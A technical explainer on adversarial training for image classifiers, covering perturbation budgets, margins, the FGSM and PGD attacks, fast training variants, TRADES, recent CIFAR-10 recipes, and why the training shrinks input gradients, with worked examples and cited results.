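# Adversarial training: how it makes models less sensitive to input perturbations, what it costs, and how it relates to backdoors

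## Adversarial examples and what it means for a model to be sensitive

Adversarial training trains a machine-learning model so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the model's output. Ordinary training fits the model to the training inputs as they are. Adversarial training first searches near each input for a version on which the model does badly, then fits the model to that version. The method grew out of work on image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013), which found that changes too slight for a person to notice can make accurate networks mislabel an image. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still treats this weakness as an unsolved problem, with networks far behind human vision in resisting such changes.

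### Scores, gaps and boundaries

A classifier is a function that takes an input x, which is a list of numbers, and outputs one score (a "logit") per class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. In CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of colour photographs in ten classes, each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 entries, usually between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function compares the scores with the correct label and returns a single number, which is large when the correct class scores poorly against the others. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the average loss.

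The logit gap is the difference between the highest score and the runner-up. The margin of an input is its distance to the nearest point on the decision boundary, where the top two scores tie, so it measures change to the input rather than a difference in scores. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the literature uses "margin" for both. The gap is called a "class margin" in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) and a "logit margin" in *Does simple trump complex?* (2025). *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) points out that the gap is easy to compute exactly, while the distance to the boundary is intractable for a deep network. However, that distance determines how much change to the input a prediction can withstand. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gap ten times larger but does not move the boundary,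 so a model can become more confident without becoming more robust.

The input gradient is the derivative of the loss (or of the logit gap) with respect to the input. It has one entry per input value, equal to the rate at which the loss or gap changes as that value changes. An attacker holds the parameters fixed and uses the input gradient, whereas training uses the derivative with respect to the parameters.

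### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example is an input x + δ that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. A norm measures the size of the perturbation δ, and a radius limits it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) includes the choice of both in the definition of robustness. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single entry. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The radius, or budget ε, is the largest size the attacker may use, and the perturbation set contains every change within it.

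Salvatore and colleagues describe an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 as the most common setting for CIFAR-10. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this budget lets an attacker raise or lower each value by up to 8. A value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker can change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each in either direction, but cannot paint a black dot on a white wall, because that takes a large change to a few values.

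An ℓ2 limit of, say, 0.5 would instead let the attacker change one colour value by half its range, about 128 levels, or change every value in the image by only 2.3 levels. Changing every value by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, well over this limit. Neither norm is a good model of human perception, since a photograph shifted by one pixel looks the same to a person but may far exceed both limits. However, each gives experimenters an explicit rule that others can reproduce.

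Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack within a fixed budget. Researchers cannot try every point in the perturbation set, so in practice they run strong attacks and count the inputs that the model misclassifies. Salvatore and colleagues note that this gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a better attack might succeed where those failed. A prediction is locally robust if it stays the same everywhere within the budget around an input, even if it is wrong.

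### Estimating the distance to the boundary

Although the exact margin is out of reach, a usable estimate takes only a few lines. Write g(x) for the gap between the predicted class and one rival class. For a small perturbation δ,

$$g(x+\delta) \approx g(x) + \nabla_x g(x) \cdot \delta .$$

The attacker wants the last term to be as negative as possible. Under an ℓ∞ budget the best move is to push every input value by the full ε, each against the sign of its own gradient entry. The gap then falls by ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, which is the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. Under an ℓ2 budget the best move is straight against the gradient, and the gap falls by ε times the gradient's ℓ2 norm. Mathematicians call the norm that appears on the gradient the dual of the norm that limits the perturbation: ℓ1 is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is its own dual. The prediction flips once the fall equals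 the gap, so

$$\text{margin} \approx \frac{\text{logit gap}}{\text{dual norm of the gap's gradient}} .$$

Elsayed and colleagues give this formula for every ℓp norm with p ≥ 1. The 2018 paper *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* derives the ℓ2 version geometrically, by replacing the curved boundary with a tangent plane and applying the formula for the distance from a point to a plane. With more than two classes, the distance is the smallest of the ratios computed for each of the other classes. The class with the second-highest score may not be the nearest. If it trails by 2 with a gradient norm of 20, its boundary is about 0.1 away, while the boundary of a third class that trails by 3 with a gradient norm of 60 is only about 0.05 away.

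A model can therefore be fragile at an input because the gap is small or because the gradient is large. A blurred photograph that might show a cat or a dog will often have a small gap, so fragility there is expected. Fragility is more troubling when the photograph is clear and the gap is large, but the gradient is so steep that the boundary is still close.

The estimated margin is exact for a linear classifier. For trained networks, *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) compares it with the distance to actual boundary points found by direct search, and reports that the estimate is significantly too small except for inputs already within 0.01 of the boundary. The estimate can also be far too large if a network is almost flat at x and steep a little further away, because the gradient at x is then tiny. Overestimating the margin is the more dangerous error when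 judging a model, because it makes the model look more robust than it is.

A guarantee needs a bound on the slope everywhere within the budget, not just at x. Such a bound is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the gap between the predicted class's logit and any rival's never changes by more than L per unit of distance. Zhao shows that if every such gap exceeds Lε, no perturbation within the budget can flip the prediction. But easily computed values of L are very large. Szegedy and colleagues bounded eight layers of AlexNet, an early image network, one at a time and got values between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 790,000. With a constant that size, a logit gap of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of roughly 0.00001, which is too small to be useful. A large bound still leaves open whether adversarial examples exist.

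### A linear example

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a classifier with two classes and a single score, s = w·x + b, which predicts one class when s is positive and the other when s is negative. Here s plays the part of the logit gap, and its gradient is simply the weight vector w. Suppose x has 3,072 entries, each weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain image scores 0.8. The budget is ε = 8/255, or about 0.0314, in the ℓ∞ norm. (The example ignores the fact that a colour value already at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction.)

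The worst perturbation lowers every input value whose weight is positive and raises every value whose weight is negative. Each change shifts the score by only 0.0314 × 0.01, about 0.0003. All 3,072 shifts point the same way, however, and together they make

$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 3072 \times 0.01 \approx 0.96 .$$

The score drops from 0.8 to about −0.16 and the prediction flips.

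Now let a coin toss decide the direction for each value. Every value still moves by the full 8/255, so this random perturbation is exactly as large as the attack in both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. But the small shifts mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and standard deviation

$$\varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_2 = \tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 0.017 .$$

A score of 0.8 is 46 standard deviations from zero, so in practice the noise will never change its sign. Someone who tested this classifier by adding noise to images would conclude it was extremely stable.

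The ratio between the two shifts is the square root of the number of inputs, about 55 here. For a 224 × 224 colour image with weights of equal size, it would be about 388. Higher dimension therefore increases the effect of an adversarial perturbation but not that of random noise.

The margin of this image is 0.8 / 30.72 ≈ 0.026, or 6.6/255, which is smaller than the budget. Doubling w and b doubles the score to 1.6 but leaves the margin at 6.6/255. If training could halve the weights while keeping the score at 0.8, the worst shift would fall to 0.48 and the margin would rise to about 13.3/255.

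### Discovery and the one-step attack

To find adversarial examples, Szegedy and colleagues took an image, chose a wrong label, and used L-BFGS, a general-purpose numerical optimiser, to search for the smallest ℓ2 change that produced that label. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, in all the networks they studied. In one demonstration, AlexNet labelled a whole set of altered photographs "ostrich".

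Their measurements show the same contrast as the linear example. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, an average adversarial distortion of 0.058 per pixel reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger distortion, caused that network no errors.

The examples also fooled other models. When the researchers enlarged the perturbations made for one network to a size of 0.1, a network with different layer sizes misclassified 98% of the perturbed examples, and a network trained on the other half of the data misclassified 43%. Noise of the same size caused an error rate under 3%.

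Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely through the input space, much as the rational numbers lie among the reals. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued for something simpler. Designers build networks out of nearly linear parts because such networks are easy to train, and in a nearly linear function of many inputs, small changes add up as they do in the example above. If so, an attacker needs no lengthy search. One computation of the loss gradient with respect to the input is enough:

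$$\delta = \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \,\text{loss}(x, y)\big),$$

where y is the correct label. This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It is the exact worst case for a linear two-class model and a cheap approximation for everything else.

Perturbations computed with this approximation made a shallow linear classifier misclassify 99.9% of MNIST digits at ε = 0.25. A maxout network (a deep network built from piecewise linear units) misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its errors. Changes this large are visible, but people can still read the digits. On a photograph from ImageNet, a much larger image collection, Goodfellow and colleagues changed a network's answer with ε = 0.007, the smallest step in an 8-bit image file.

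The shallow classifier's failure is probably the best evidence for the linear explanation, since depth and extreme nonlinearity can't account for it. The linear explanation also accounts for transfer, because models trained on the same task learn similar weights, so one perturbation lines up with all of them. When the maxout network and a shallow linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time.

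*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) provides evidence against the strict version, which assumes that the network is linear around the input. It counts exactly how many linear pieces a network's function passes through between an image and its FGSM counterpart. There are many, and more than in random directions. However, the count doesn't measure how much the slope changes between pieces, and a line with many slight bends can still be close to straight. The finding rules out exact linearity, but FGSM needs only a gradient that keeps roughly the right signs across the perturbation budget. Other explanations are still possible, including reliance on features that predict the label well but break under small changes, and the high-dimensional geometry that Salvatore and colleagues favour.

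Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples, also trained on them. They mixed a constantly refreshed pool of them into the MNIST training data and cut test error from 1.6% to below 1.2%, but generating each example required a computationally intensive optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues were the first to train on FGSM examples, giving the clean and perturbed losses equal weight at each step. This reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random ±ε noise instead left it at 86.2%, much as the cancellation in the linear example would predict. The 17.9% was measured only against a one-step attack. Later work adopted a multi-step search, projected gradient descent (PGD), and explicitly aimed to minimise the worst-case loss.

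### Attacks that begin before training

The attacks discussed so far alter an input after training. An attacker may instead tamper with the examples a model learns from, which is called poisoning. One purpose of poisoning is to plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chooses. This condition, called the trigger, is usually a pattern added to the input. Zhao warns that a defence against one kind of attack may not work against the other, and that adversarial training may make a classifier less sensitive to small changes in its inputs without detecting a backdoor in the training set.

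## Choosing the perturbations and running the training

Anyone who trains a robust model must first choose the set of perturbations to train against, because the training prepares the model only for those. Most work on images uses the ℓ∞ norm, with a limit that depends on the dataset. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) used 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) used 2/255 for ImageNet.

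MNIST probably tolerates such a large budget because its digits are nearly black and white. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their robust MNIST network had turned into a set of thresholds. It used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so changes to dark enough pixels had no effect. Thresholding would not work this way on natural photographs. The budget also cannot usefully exceed 0.5, because a larger one would let an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey.

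The perturbation budget of 8/255 for small colour images is a convention for comparing methods, not the result of a calculation. Mądry and colleagues trained at that budget and invited others to attack the resulting network. Later papers kept the number to make their results comparable, and RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, also ranks CIFAR-10 models at 8/255. In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) call the choice arbitrary and cite experiments in which its usual justification, that people cannot see changes this small, did not consistently hold. For defending against a real attacker, what that attacker can do is therefore a better starting point for choosing the budget.

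Training with a larger budget can make a network more robust to large perturbations, but it can also lower clean accuracy or make training fail. Ding and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks at several budgets. The one trained at 8/255 reached 85.1% clean accuracy and 46.5% robust accuracy at 8/255. Doubling the training budget to 16/255 raised robust accuracy at 16/255 from 12.3% to 22.7%, but clean accuracy fell to 68.9% and robust accuracy at 8/255 did not improve. Training at 24/255 failed, and the network did little better than guessing among the ten classes. Increasing the budget gradually from zero over the first 50 epochs (passes through the training data) prevented this failure, and the network reached 58.4% clean accuracy by the end of training.

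### A separate budget for each image

A single ε also applies the same limit to every image, though some are much more ambiguous than others. Ding and colleagues propose max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, which gives each training image its own budget. If the model classifies an image correctly, an attack picks a direction, and a bisection search along that direction then finds the point where the prediction flips. The distance to that point becomes the image's new budget. The model trains on the image at that point, unless the distance exceeds a ceiling chosen in advance. If the model misclassifies an image, it trains on the unmodified image.

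A theorem about how training with a fixed ε affects the margin supports training right at the boundary. If ε is smaller than an image's margin, a training step that reduces the worst loss within ε also raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, the worst point lies beyond the boundary, where the model is already wrong. Reducing the loss there raises only an upper bound on the margin, and the boundary may move closer to the image.

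This seems to happen in practice. In a CIFAR-10 experiment with ℓ2 perturbations, 37.8% of sampled training images still had margins below 0.05 after fixed-budget training, compared with 20.4% after MMA training. MMA also works well when its ceiling is set too high. With a ceiling of 32/255, it gave 84.4% clean accuracy and 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255. But TRADES, a fixed-budget method described below, reached 52.9% at 8/255 in the same comparison and fell behind MMA only at budgets of 16/255 and above. MMA is therefore mainly useful when the size of the attack is unknown.

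### The objective

Mądry and colleagues keep the average that ordinary training minimises, but replace the loss at each input with the largest loss anywhere in its perturbation set S:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

Here θ denotes the model's parameters, L is the loss, and the expectation is an average over the data. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the perturbation depends on the current parameters, so adversarial examples computed once before training would soon be out of date.

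Under this objective, training succeeds at an input if the largest loss around it is small enough that no perturbation in S can change the prediction. Confirming this requires the true maximum, but for a deep network the inner problem has many local maxima. FGSM, the one-step attack, solves a linearised version of the inner problem. A longer search does better but is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation.

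### Why the worst input is enough

Suppose for now that the search does find the worst perturbation δ*. Training must then reduce the worst-case loss

$$\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y),$$

and δ* itself depends on θ. One might expect to need the derivative of the whole search with respect to the parameters. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, makes this unnecessary. If the loss is differentiable in θ with a continuous gradient, and δ* is the only maximiser, then

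$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y).$$

Each training step can hold the perturbation fixed at δ* and take the ordinary training gradient at x + δ*. A small change in the parameters may also move the best perturbation, but at an interior maximum the loss is flat in δ, so this movement has no first-order effect on the loss. At a corner of the ℓ∞ box, the best perturbation typically stays the same.

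The linear classifier from earlier is an easy case to check. For an image x of the positive class, the worst score within the budget is w·x + b − ε‖w‖₁. If no weight is zero, the derivative of this score with respect to w is x − ε sign(w), which is the worst-case image. Finding that image first and then differentiating the ordinary score, with the image held fixed, gives the same answer.

Real networks break the conditions in several ways. ReLU units, for example, have kinks where the derivative jumps, although Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on one. Ties, where several perturbations produce the same maximum loss, are a more serious problem. Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary of the theorem, that the worst-case loss falls in the direction of the negative gradient at any one maximiser. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial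 Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step in that direction increases the worst-case loss, however small the learning rate.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with loss gradients (1, 1) and (−2, 1). A step of size η against (1, 1) changes both parameters by −η. The loss at the first perturbation falls by 2η, but the loss at the second rises by η, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering only the second parameter would have reduced both losses. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains, in discussing the counterexample, that a safe direction has to take every maximiser into account.

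Near ties for the highest loss are probably not rare, though exact ties may be. Mądry and colleagues found many separate local maxima with very similar losses around a single image. If the two highest losses are close, a small enough training step still helps, but a larger one may just replace one worst case with another.

Latorre and colleagues built a corrected update that raised robustness faster early in training on CIFAR-10 and was more stable. But the uncorrected update performed better on networks that combine ReLU units with batch normalisation, a common design, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. Danskin's theorem is therefore a good reason to try the uncorrected update, but the evidence for relying on it comes from experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples falls steadily during training and the resulting networks withstand attacks that ordinary ones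 do not.

An imperfect search can miss the perturbation with the highest loss, in which case training minimizes an underestimate of the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues justify a training step taken at a local maximum by restricting the perturbation set to a region where that maximum is the highest point. The step then makes progress against an attacker confined to that region, but the model may be no harder to fool for an attacker who searches elsewhere. In an extreme case from their CIFAR-10 results, a wide network trained on FGSM examples correctly classified 95.1% of FGSM-perturbed test images, 90.3% of clean ones, and 0.0% of those perturbed by a seven-step attack.

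### The inner attack

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, is used here to increase the loss. In the following pseudocode, α is the step size, K the number of steps and η the learning rate.

```
for each minibatch (x, y):
    δ = random values, uniform in [−ε, ε]

    repeat K times:
        g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
        δ = δ + α · sign(g)
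        δ = clip(δ, −ε, ε)           # stay within the budget
        δ = clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x    # stay a valid image

    θ = θ − η · gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
```

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and K = 7.

A colour value of 120 might currently have a perturbation of +7/255. If the gradient entry is positive, the step adds 2/255 and brings the perturbation to 9/255. This is over the budget, so the clip, or projection, reduces it to 8/255, and the value becomes 128. If the next gradient entry is negative, the perturbation drops to 6/255 and the value to 126. For a colour value of 250, a perturbation of 8/255 would give 258, which is above the maximum of 255, so the last clip reduces the perturbation to 5/255.

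The step size and the number of steps together determine how far a perturbation can move. Seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, and the box is 16/255 wide. From a random start, most values can therefore reach either edge, but a value that starts near −8/255 cannot reach +8/255. Larger steps cover the distance sooner but follow a curved loss less closely. Under an ℓ2 budget, each step instead follows the gradient itself, rescaled to length α, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

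The random start keeps the search from following the same path every time. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in several restarts per minibatch, because each image gets a new random start whenever it reappears in training.

Mądry and colleagues tested how good this search is by starting PGD from 100,000 random points for each of five test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and comparing the final losses. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the box, but their losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other attacks relying only on gradients would not find much higher maxima. They admit that isolated higher maxima may exist, and a gradient search would be a poor way to find them.

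Measuring robustness takes more than seven attack steps. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 50.0% against the seven-step attack and 45.8% against 20 steps of the same size. The robust accuracy in a training log is therefore usually too high.

Using fewer attack steps in training also reduces robustness. In *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019), Shafahi, Xu and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, and tested them with a 20-step attack. Going from two steps to seven in training raised robust accuracy from 17.1% to 22.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 67.9% to 59.9%.

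### Counting the passes

Computing a gradient takes a forward pass through the network to get the loss and a backward pass to get the derivatives. Ordinary training does this once per weight update. PGD training does it once per attack step and once more for the update, so a ten-step attack needs 11 forward-backward passes per update instead of 1. The measured slowdown is close to this ratio. Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary CIFAR-10 training and 5,418 minutes for seven-step PGD training, a factor of 6.9, compared with the factor of 8 expected from the number of passes.

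Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a backward pass can produce the gradients for the parameters and the input at the same time, but PGD training uses only one of them in each pass. Their "free" training uses both after each pass, updating the parameters and moving the perturbation by one step of size ε. It repeats this m times on each minibatch and divides the number of epochs by m, so the total number of passes is the same as in ordinary training.

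The drawback is that each input step uses a gradient from before the latest weight update, and each new minibatch starts from the perturbation left over from the previous one, which was computed for different images. This did little harm on CIFAR-10, where free training with m = 8 took 785 minutes and reached 46.8% robust accuracy against a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the seven-step model. With m = 2 it reached only 33.9%. But larger values of m reduce clean accuracy, since the network sees the same images many times in a row.

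Wong and colleagues returned to the one-step attack but added a random start. Their method draws δ uniformly from the box, takes one FGSM step, clips the result, and updates the weights, using two passes in total. When δ started at zero instead, the trained model had 0.00% robust accuracy against a strong PGD attack.

They also borrowed general speed-ups from a fast-training competition, including lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results with these speed-ups applied to every method. Robust accuracy is the accuracy against a 50-step attack with ten restarts and perturbations of up to 8/255.

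| Training method | Passes per weight update | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, random start, α = 10/255 | 2 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Free, m = 8 | 1 | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, 7 steps | 8 | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

A training run's total computation depends on the number of gradient computations per update and the number of updates. Free training needs the fewest per update but took longer than single-step training, so it must have needed more updates.

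Wong and colleagues describe single-step training as being as effective as PGD training. That is true if the comparison is with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had published, but PGD training with the same speed-ups does 4.6 points better than single-step training. The gap grows with the perturbation budget. At 16/255, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports 22.2% for single-step training with a random start and 30.7% for ten-step PGD. It attributes the benefit of the random start to perturbations being shorter on average, which makes a linear approximation of the loss more accurate.

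A model in single-step training can also lose all its robustness to multi-step attacks partway through a run, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Lin (2025) writes in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* that this problem still hinders the method. Work on faster training continues, and *SORA* (2026) uses free training with m = 8 and plain FGSM training as baselines. Training with a multi-step attack is the safer choice for a model meant for deployment, if enough compute is available. The faster methods are more useful for trying out settings.

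### Two losses

The objective so far computes the cross-entropy loss only on the perturbed image, using the correct label. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), uses separate loss terms for accuracy on clean images and for the stability of predictions around them.

It starts from an identity. The natural error is one minus the clean accuracy, and the robust error is one minus the robust accuracy under a perfect attack. Every input that counts towards the robust error is either wrong already, or right but so close to the decision boundary that some perturbation within the budget flips it. Zhang and colleagues call the share of inputs in the latter group the boundary error, so

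$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Reducing one part can increase the other. Zhang and colleagues imagine inputs spread evenly along a line, with the correct label switching after every interval of length ε. A classifier that follows the labels perfectly has a natural error of 0, but an allowed perturbation can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and its natural and robust errors are both 50%.

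Neither part of the error can be minimised directly, because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient. TRADES replaces each part with a smooth loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\delta \in S} L\big(f(x), f(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here f(x) is the model's vector of class probabilities. The left-hand term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The other term measures how far a perturbation can move the model's prediction away from its prediction on the clean image, and β sets its weight. (Zhang and colleagues write 1/λ for the weight that later papers call β.)

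In the training loop, the inner attack now maximises disagreement with f(x) rather than with the label. Disagreement is lowest at δ = 0, where its gradient is zero, so Zhang and colleagues add Gaussian noise of size 0.001 to move the starting point away from there. The update then runs both the clean and the perturbed image through the network, so an update with a ten-step attack takes about 12 passes in total.

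The stability term doesn't use labels, so it can also be applied to unlabelled images during training. For the same reason, it stabilises wrong predictions as well as right ones, and only the clean loss corrects the wrong ones.

Two of the CIFAR-10 models that Zhang and colleagues trained, at a budget of 0.031 (very slightly under 8/255), show what β does. With β = 1, clean accuracy was 88.64% and robust accuracy 49.14%. The natural error was therefore 11.36% and the boundary error 39.50%. With β = 6, the natural error rose to 15.08% and the boundary error fell to 28.31%, which is a net gain of about 7.5 points in robust accuracy. (These boundary errors are lower bounds, because measured robust accuracy is an upper bound.)

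Mądry and colleagues' model scored 47.0% against the same 20-step attack, 9.6 points below TRADES with β = 6. Ding and colleagues later used a much larger set of attacks to compare a TRADES model with their own PGD-trained model, and TRADES led by about 6.5 points (52.9% against 46.5%). The advantage looks real, though smaller than first reported.

### What a recent recipe adds

The training loop has changed little. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues still used ten-step TRADES at 8/255 for CIFAR-10, but they added synthetic data, weight averaging and smoothed labels, and used a different type of network. Their largest model reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard suite of several strong attacks. The evidence is stronger for some of these changes than for others.

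The evidence is strongest for adding synthetic data. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, supplied 50 million extra images, and the default training mix was 80% generated and 20% real. Against a 40-step PGD attack, the smaller of the two networks reached 56.9% robust accuracy when trained only on real images, 73.5% with the default mix, and 73.8% with 90% generated images. Clean accuracy rose from 77.2% to over 94%. Label smoothing, β, model size and training length each affected robust accuracy far less.

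Wu and colleagues chose β = 3. Raising β from 2 to 6 changed robust accuracy by only about half a point but lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1%, so a low β seems the better choice with this much data. Label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, added about half a point of robust accuracy.

Weight averaging keeps a running average of the parameters during training and uses that average for testing. The setup for convolutional networks uses a decay of 0.995, so the average covers roughly the last 200 updates. Wu and colleagues took this technique from a 2023 recipe by Wang and colleagues. Their sensitivity tests cover label smoothing, β, the data mix, model size and training length, but not averaging, so they don't show how much it contributes.

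Wu and colleagues' main claim concerns architecture. They replaced the usual wide residual network, a convolutional design, with a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and relates them to one another. After 2,000 epochs, the smaller transformer scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 70.7% scored by a wide residual network with three times as many parameters. Most of the remaining improvement, to 75.0%, came from using a larger transformer and training for 10,000 epochs.

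The choice of optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight updates) mattered much more for the transformer than for a wide residual network. The transformer reached only 75.1% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual choice for residual networks, but 94.4% with a newer optimiser called Lion. The wide residual network gained almost nothing from the same switch. Someone who changes the architecture should therefore expect to tune the optimiser again.

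Recipes also differ on early stopping, which guards against robust overfitting, the tendency of robust accuracy on test images to fall late in training. Wang and colleagues set aside 1,024 training images, attacked them with 40-step PGD after every epoch, and kept the best version of the model. Wu and colleagues trained on all the images and used the last version, to keep the process simple. They may have been able to skip early stopping because they had 50 million generated images. Skipping it would be risky with a small dataset and no generator.

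## Why the training reduces input gradients

Networks trained with the PGD objective or TRADES have far smaller input gradients than ordinarily trained ones, even though neither objective contains an input gradient. Both measure only how a network does on clean and perturbed images. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the input gradient of the loss on ImageNet photographs. Its ℓ1 norm averaged 3,892 for an ordinarily trained Swin transformer (a type of vision transformer) and 37 for an adversarially trained one of the same design. A first-order approximation of the worst-case loss explains why the gradient shrinks.

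### From the worst-case loss to a gradient penalty

Hold the parameters fixed and write L(x) for the loss at an image x with its correct label. For a small perturbation δ,

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta .$$

The worst perturbation follows as it did for the logit gap, except that the attacker now wants an increase. Under an ℓ∞ budget, every entry moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which gives

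$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \lVert \nabla_x L(x) \rVert_1 .$$

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, so to this approximation it is ordinary training plus a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient, with weight ε.

More generally, training against perturbations bounded in the ℓp norm penalises the gradient's dual norm, which is the ℓq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1. Suppose an input has two entries and the gradient is (3, −4). An ℓ∞ attacker moves both entries by ε and raises the loss by 7ε. An ℓ2 attacker moves along the gradient and raises it by 5ε. An ℓ1 attacker, who has a limit on the total change, changes only the second entry, where the gradient is steeper, and raises the loss by 4ε.

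In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues state this result as a lemma and use it to connect two older ideas. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on equal parts clean and FGSM-perturbed images, which to first order is equivalent to adding an ℓ1 penalty on the loss gradient with weight ε/2. Drucker and LeCun introduced the ℓ2 version of the penalty in 1991 as "double backpropagation" to improve accuracy on new data.

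### Logistic regression, where the score needs no approximation

Logistic regression is the two-class linear classifier from earlier, trained with cross-entropy. Let y be +1 or −1 depending on the correct class, and let s = w·x + b be the score. The loss is ln(1 + e^(−ys)), which always falls as ys rises, so the attacker simply makes ys as low as possible. Because s is linear in x, the lowest value is exactly ys − ε‖w‖₁, and

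$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta) = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{-(ys - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1)}\big).$$

The image in the earlier example had a score of 0.8, and an attacker with a budget of 8/255 could lower it by 0.96 (0.964 before rounding). If the positive class is correct, the clean loss is 0.371 and the exact worst-case loss is 0.778.

The first-order estimate is lower. At a score of 0.8, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.31, which is also the rate at which the loss rises as the score falls. The estimate is therefore 0.371 + 0.31 × 0.964, or 0.670. It is 0.108 too low because it uses a slope of 0.31 throughout, while the actual slope steepens to 0.54 as the score falls to −0.16. Adding the second-order term raises the estimate to 0.769, which accounts for most of the difference. The error grows roughly with the square of the budget, so with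 a budget of 1/255 the first-order estimate is too low by only 0.0016.

Random noise of the same size raises the expected loss by only about 0.00003, so training on it penalizes the model's gradient very little.

Adversarial training also shrinks the weights. In the exact formula, the derivative of the worst-case score contains −ε sign(w), so each update moves every weight towards zero by the same amount, on top of the ordinary update. Weights that contribute little to correct classification shrink to zero, while useful ones can keep their size. An ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights has a similar effect, but its pull towards zero stays constant throughout training. In adversarial training, the ℓ1 term is subtracted from the score inside the loss, so the pull weakens once the worst-case score is well on the correct side.

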